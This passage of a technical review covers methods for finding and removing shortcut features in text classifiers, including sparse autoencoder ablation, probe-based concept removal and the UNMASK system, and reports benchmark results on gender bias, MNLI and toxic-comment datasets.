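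Karvonen and colleagues scored more than 200 SAEs on four pairs of occupations and four pairs of Amazon product categories. In the Amazon pairs, the shortcut was the review's sentiment. They varied the number of disabled features from 5 to 500 and based their main results on 20, which they considered practical for a person to examine. For most types of SAE, larger dictionaries gave lower scores. The researchers suspect that a larger dictionary splits a concept such as gender into many narrow features, so disabling 20 features removes less of the concept. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together, mostly avoided this problem on Gemma-2-2B but had no such advantage on the smaller Pythia-160M. Splitting would make each feature easier for a human inspector to name, but the inspector would have to find more of them.

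### Scores from single and combined autoencoders

*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports scores for three language models, each with 20 gender features disabled. It compares single SAEs with "boosted" groups of eight, in which each new SAE learns to reconstruct what the earlier ones missed. Boosting therefore addresses one weakness of SHIFT, which leaves the SAE's error in the vector, where nobody can inspect it. On Gemma, the eight SAEs together accounted for 99.5% of the variance in the vectors, compared with 92.0% for one.

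| Occupations | Pythia-70M, single | Pythia-70M, boosted | Pythia-160M, single | Pythia-160M, boosted | Gemma-2-2B, single | Gemma-2-2B, boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor, nurse | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Architect, journalist | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.80 | −0.39 | −0.53 |
| Surgeon, psychologist | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Attorney, teacher | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.34 | −0.13 | 0.24 |

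Boosting raised the average score in eleven of the twelve cases, though several of the gains were small. In the twelfth, architects and journalists on Gemma, the score started below zero and fell further. The program disabled the features it ranked highest, and the classifier lost accuracy on the task it was supposed to learn.

The scores for Pythia-70M are low given that SHIFT had recovered 0.86 of the gap on the same language model. But Marks and colleagues disabled 55 features across 16 SAEs, while Gadgil's team disabled 20 features from a single SAE trained on far less text. Still, the 2024 tests showed that a single SAE can be enough. Disabling features automatically can therefore produce anything from almost no repair to a nearly complete one, depending on the dictionary and the number of features.

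Gadgil and colleagues also tried averaging eight SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. On Pythia-70M, this lowered the score for professors and nurses from 0.039 to 0.021. They suggest that the group contained many near-copies of the same gender features, so disabling 20 features left other copies in place. A person who recognised the copies could disable them all, but a program with a fixed limit of 20 could not go further.

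### Labels that an inspector does not need

In the version with a language-model judge, the judge decides which of the biased classifier's own features are unrelated to the intended classes. This requires a description of the task but no labels for the shortcut. The version in *SAEBench* requires a gender label for every biography used to train the probe, so somebody must already know that gender is the problem.

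This is reasonable for a benchmark, because researchers choose datasets with a known shortcut. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that such tests cover only concepts with reliable labels, a small part of what a language model represents. The need for labels is a greater limitation for a developer with a faulty classifier. FIND's workers could reject the newsgroup members' names on sight, but a probe would have needed labels showing which messages mentioned them.

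### When the probe learns the wrong thing

Probes can also mislead about which features belong to the shortcut. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) examines older methods that train a probe for an unwanted concept and delete the direction it uses. If the concept and the task are correlated, the probe is likely to use evidence about the task as well. The paper proves that this can happen even when the concept's own features would be enough for the probe to classify every case correctly.

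This happens because training favours a wide margin, which is the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples. Suppose each biography has only two numbers, one for occupation (positive for nurses) and one for gender (positive for women). The hardest cases for a gender probe are a female nurse at (1, 1) and a male professor at (−1, −1). A probe that uses only gender separates them, and each lies at a distance of 1 from the boundary. If the probe instead uses weights of 0.6 for occupation and 0.8 for gender, the distance grows to 1.4. As long as female professors and male nurses have strong enough gender values, they stay on the correct side and this second probe has the wider margin.

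Removing this probe's direction w from a vector z, where w has length one, gives

z′ = z − (w · z)w

An attempt to remove gender moves a female nurse from (1, 2) to (−0.32, 0.24) and a male nurse from (1, −3) to (2.08, −1.56). A classifier that uses only the first number labeled both people correctly before the change. It now labels the woman a professor, so the attempt has introduced a gender bias into a classifier that was fair.

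Kumar and colleagues show that repeating the procedure does not undo this damage and can eventually remove all the information in the vector. In their experiments on four datasets, the procedure removed more task information as the correlation between the task and the concept grew, until the classifier did no better than chance. They also tested an alternative, training the classifier against a probe, which left much of the unwanted concept in place.

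With SAEs, the program uses the probe to rank features and then subtracts whole features, so it does not delete the tilted direction. But a tilted probe can still rank a useful feature near the top. In the example, a feature that detects nursing would have a first factor of 0.6. If it averaged 0.9 in women's biographies and 0.1 in men's, its score for gender would be 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.48, and the program might disable it. If equal shares of the men and women in the probe's data were nurses, the averages would be equal and the score would be zero. Balanced data therefore protects against this error, as does a person or language model that reads the feature and recognises that it detects nursing.

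The negative scores on Gemma are what one would expect if the program sometimes disabled useful features, although Gadgil and colleagues report no inspection that would confirm this. The benchmark can detect such damage because it measures accuracy on the intended task. If it measured only whether gender had become harder to predict, the same damage would raise the score.

### Doubts about the score and the autoencoders

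*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the benchmark and concluded that researchers should stop using the removal score to evaluate SAEs. Chanin repeated each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. With ten features disabled, the average score was 0.174, and the scores of two single runs had to differ by at least 0.031 for the difference to be reliable. With 500 disabled, the average was 0.351 and the required difference was 0.086.

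Averaging several runs would reduce that noise, but other faults are harder to fix. With 500 features disabled, the score fell as SAEs received more training. With ten disabled, it still fell for two of the four SAEs in one comparison. Chanin also built artificial data from 16,384 known features to check how well SAEs recovered them. When the test disabled many features, SAEs that had recovered the known features better tended to get lower removal scores.

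These results conflict with the 2024 paper, where the average score rose during training and reached 85% of its final level in the first tenth. Longer training may explain the difference, since the earlier SAEs were trained on 200 million tokens and Chanin's on 1.5 billion. The audit undermines rankings of SAEs, which were the main use of the 0.81 correlation, but it does not invalidate the individual results. If a classifier's accuracy on balanced biographies rises from 72% to 91%, disabling those features helped that classifier, whether or not the same score identifies the best SAE.

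SAEs may also be the wrong tool once labels are available. Karvonen and colleagues state that baseline methods beat SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks. Chanin cites Kantamneni and colleagues among those who question how SAEs compare with supervised methods, which learn directly from labelled examples. He found that a test based on their work, with 113 datasets instead of five, was the most reliable of those he audited.

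The evidence for SAEs is more favourable on readability. In *SAEBench*, a language model wrote a description of each feature and then used it to predict which texts would activate the feature. SAE features did clearly better on this test than individual neurons or the principal components of the vectors. The strongest reason to use an SAE is therefore that somebody will read the features. A fully automatic procedure with labels for the shortcut makes little use of their readability.

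### UNMASK: searching the texts for shortcuts

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated the discovery of shortcuts without requiring labels for them. Its system searches the training texts for patterns and then tests whether the classifier depends on them, without examining any hidden features.

A language model reads batches of training texts, without their class labels, and proposes surface patterns that are not logically necessary for the task. It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text, such as a check for the word "never". Another language model examines the code for errors. The system then merges duplicates and runs the remaining checks on the labelled data to see which patterns correlate with a class.

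It measures the association with an odds ratio. In MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled as entailment, neutral or contradiction, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present. A pattern must pass a significance test corrected for the large number of comparisons, then pass again on separate data.

An association in the data doesn't prove that a classifier uses it. UNMASK therefore looks at texts where the pattern is present but the associated class is wrong, and checks whether the classifier still predicts that class unusually often. For patterns that pass, GPT-4o makes small edits that remove the pattern while keeping the correct answer the same. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a different model, Qwen3-32B, checks the meaning. For each pair of texts, the effect is

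Δp = p(class | edited text) − p(class | original text)

UNMASK treats a pattern as a shortcut that the classifier relies on if removing it lowers the probability of the associated class by enough on average and the drop is statistically significant. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label. But the edits often removed several patterns at once, so the measured effect can overstate the effect of each pattern alone.

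### Results on sentence pairs and toxic comments

On MNLI, UNMASK selected ten patterns, including negation and several forms of word overlap between the two sentences. The causal test confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. One pattern paired "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. A purely statistical filter would have ranked it highly because its odds ratio was 10.01, but neither classifier depended on it.

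The researchers then used the confirmed patterns to retrain the classifiers. In the simplest method, deep feature reweighting, the system sorts texts into groups by class and by whether the pattern is present, takes equal numbers from each group, and retrains only the output layer. The pattern then no longer helps to predict the class. Like the last step of FIND, this method keeps the extractor frozen and trains a new output layer, but it balances the data instead of disabling features.

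On sentence pairs, that method lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by 3.4 percentage points without a compensating gain in robustness. The best result came from training the whole classifier alongside a simple model that used only the shortcuts, with extra weight for rare combinations of pattern and class. On HANS, a test in which word overlap is a misleading clue, this raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. BERT's score varied by more than four points between runs, about a third of its gain.

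Ravuru and Srivastava also tried LEACE, which calculates the directions associated with the patterns and projects them out of the vectors. This was the closest of their methods to disabling hidden features, and it lowered BERT's score on MNLI by about 15 points. Kumar's team did not analyse LEACE, but the drop is consistent with their warning that removing a concept can also remove evidence needed for the task.

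CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity and for eight demographic identities, gave almost the opposite ranking. The researchers measured accuracy separately for toxic and non-toxic comments about each identity and reported the lowest of the 16 results. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Version | BERT, worst group | RoBERTa, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.0% | 55.7% |
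| Output layer retrained on UNMASK's groups | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| LEACE | 65.4% | 64.6% |

An earlier study had reached 70.1% accuracy on the worst group with the same kind of retraining on hand-labelled groups. UNMASK matched that result without demographic labels, and BERT's average accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 91.0%. Using a language model's proposed patterns without testing them statistically gave only about 65% on the worst group, so the statistical filtering contributed much of the gain. The causal test contributed less. Leaving out the one pattern that failed a stricter version of the test raised BERT's result by 1.2 points, which is within the variation between runs.

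Six of UNMASK's ten patterns contained identity terms, and together they covered six of the eight identities. The two missing identities were "male" and "female", the groups at issue in FIND's experiments on bias. A human inspector who had read about those experiments would probably have looked for gender first.

Another of the ten patterns was derogatory language. The classifiers depended on it, but a moderator would call it a good reason to label a comment toxic. The causal test shows that a classifier uses a pattern, but not whether it should. The same difficulty arose when FIND's annotator disabled every feature that involved gender words in abusive tweets. With one of the other training methods, UNMASK's patterns made BERT more accurate than simple word statistics did on non-toxic comments about each of the eight identities but less accurate on toxic ones, so it raised fewer false alarms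 but missed more abuse.

### Sentiment words that were not shortcuts

The researchers used sentiment as a control, because words such as "terrible" are legitimate evidence of a negative review. UNMASK's statistical filter selected ten patterns for film review sentences from SST-2 and ten for longer reviews from IMDB. Their average odds ratios were 4.94 and 5.14, both higher than that of "never" in MNLI. Five of the SST-2 patterns and eight of the IMDB patterns occurred often enough for the causal test, which showed that BERT exploited none of them. The test's edits changed the probability of the associated class by less than one percentage point on average.

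The test shows that BERT's prediction matched the opinion in the review and did not depend on one particular word for it. BERT may still have used sentiment words, because each edit had to keep the review negative. GPT-4o could remove "terrible" only if the rest of the text, or a replacement such as "awful", still expressed the same opinion.

When the researchers retrained the IMDB classifier on the unconfirmed patterns anyway, debiasing lowered accuracy slightly, from 92.07% to 91.85% with the new output layer and to 92.04% with the other method. These figures come from one training run. The test reviews were of the same kind as the training data, so the test could not have shown a benefit on texts from elsewhere.

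The sentiment result is the more encouraging part of the study for anyone who wants to avoid discarding good evidence, because a program that trusted odds ratios alone would have flagged many of the words a sentiment classifier needs. But the safeguard covers only patterns that the system can propose. Ravuru and Srivastava note that shortcuts based on topic, style or meaning cannot be written as a fixed check on the text. Someone who reads passages that activate a hidden feature may recognise such a shortcut even if they cannot write a rule for it.
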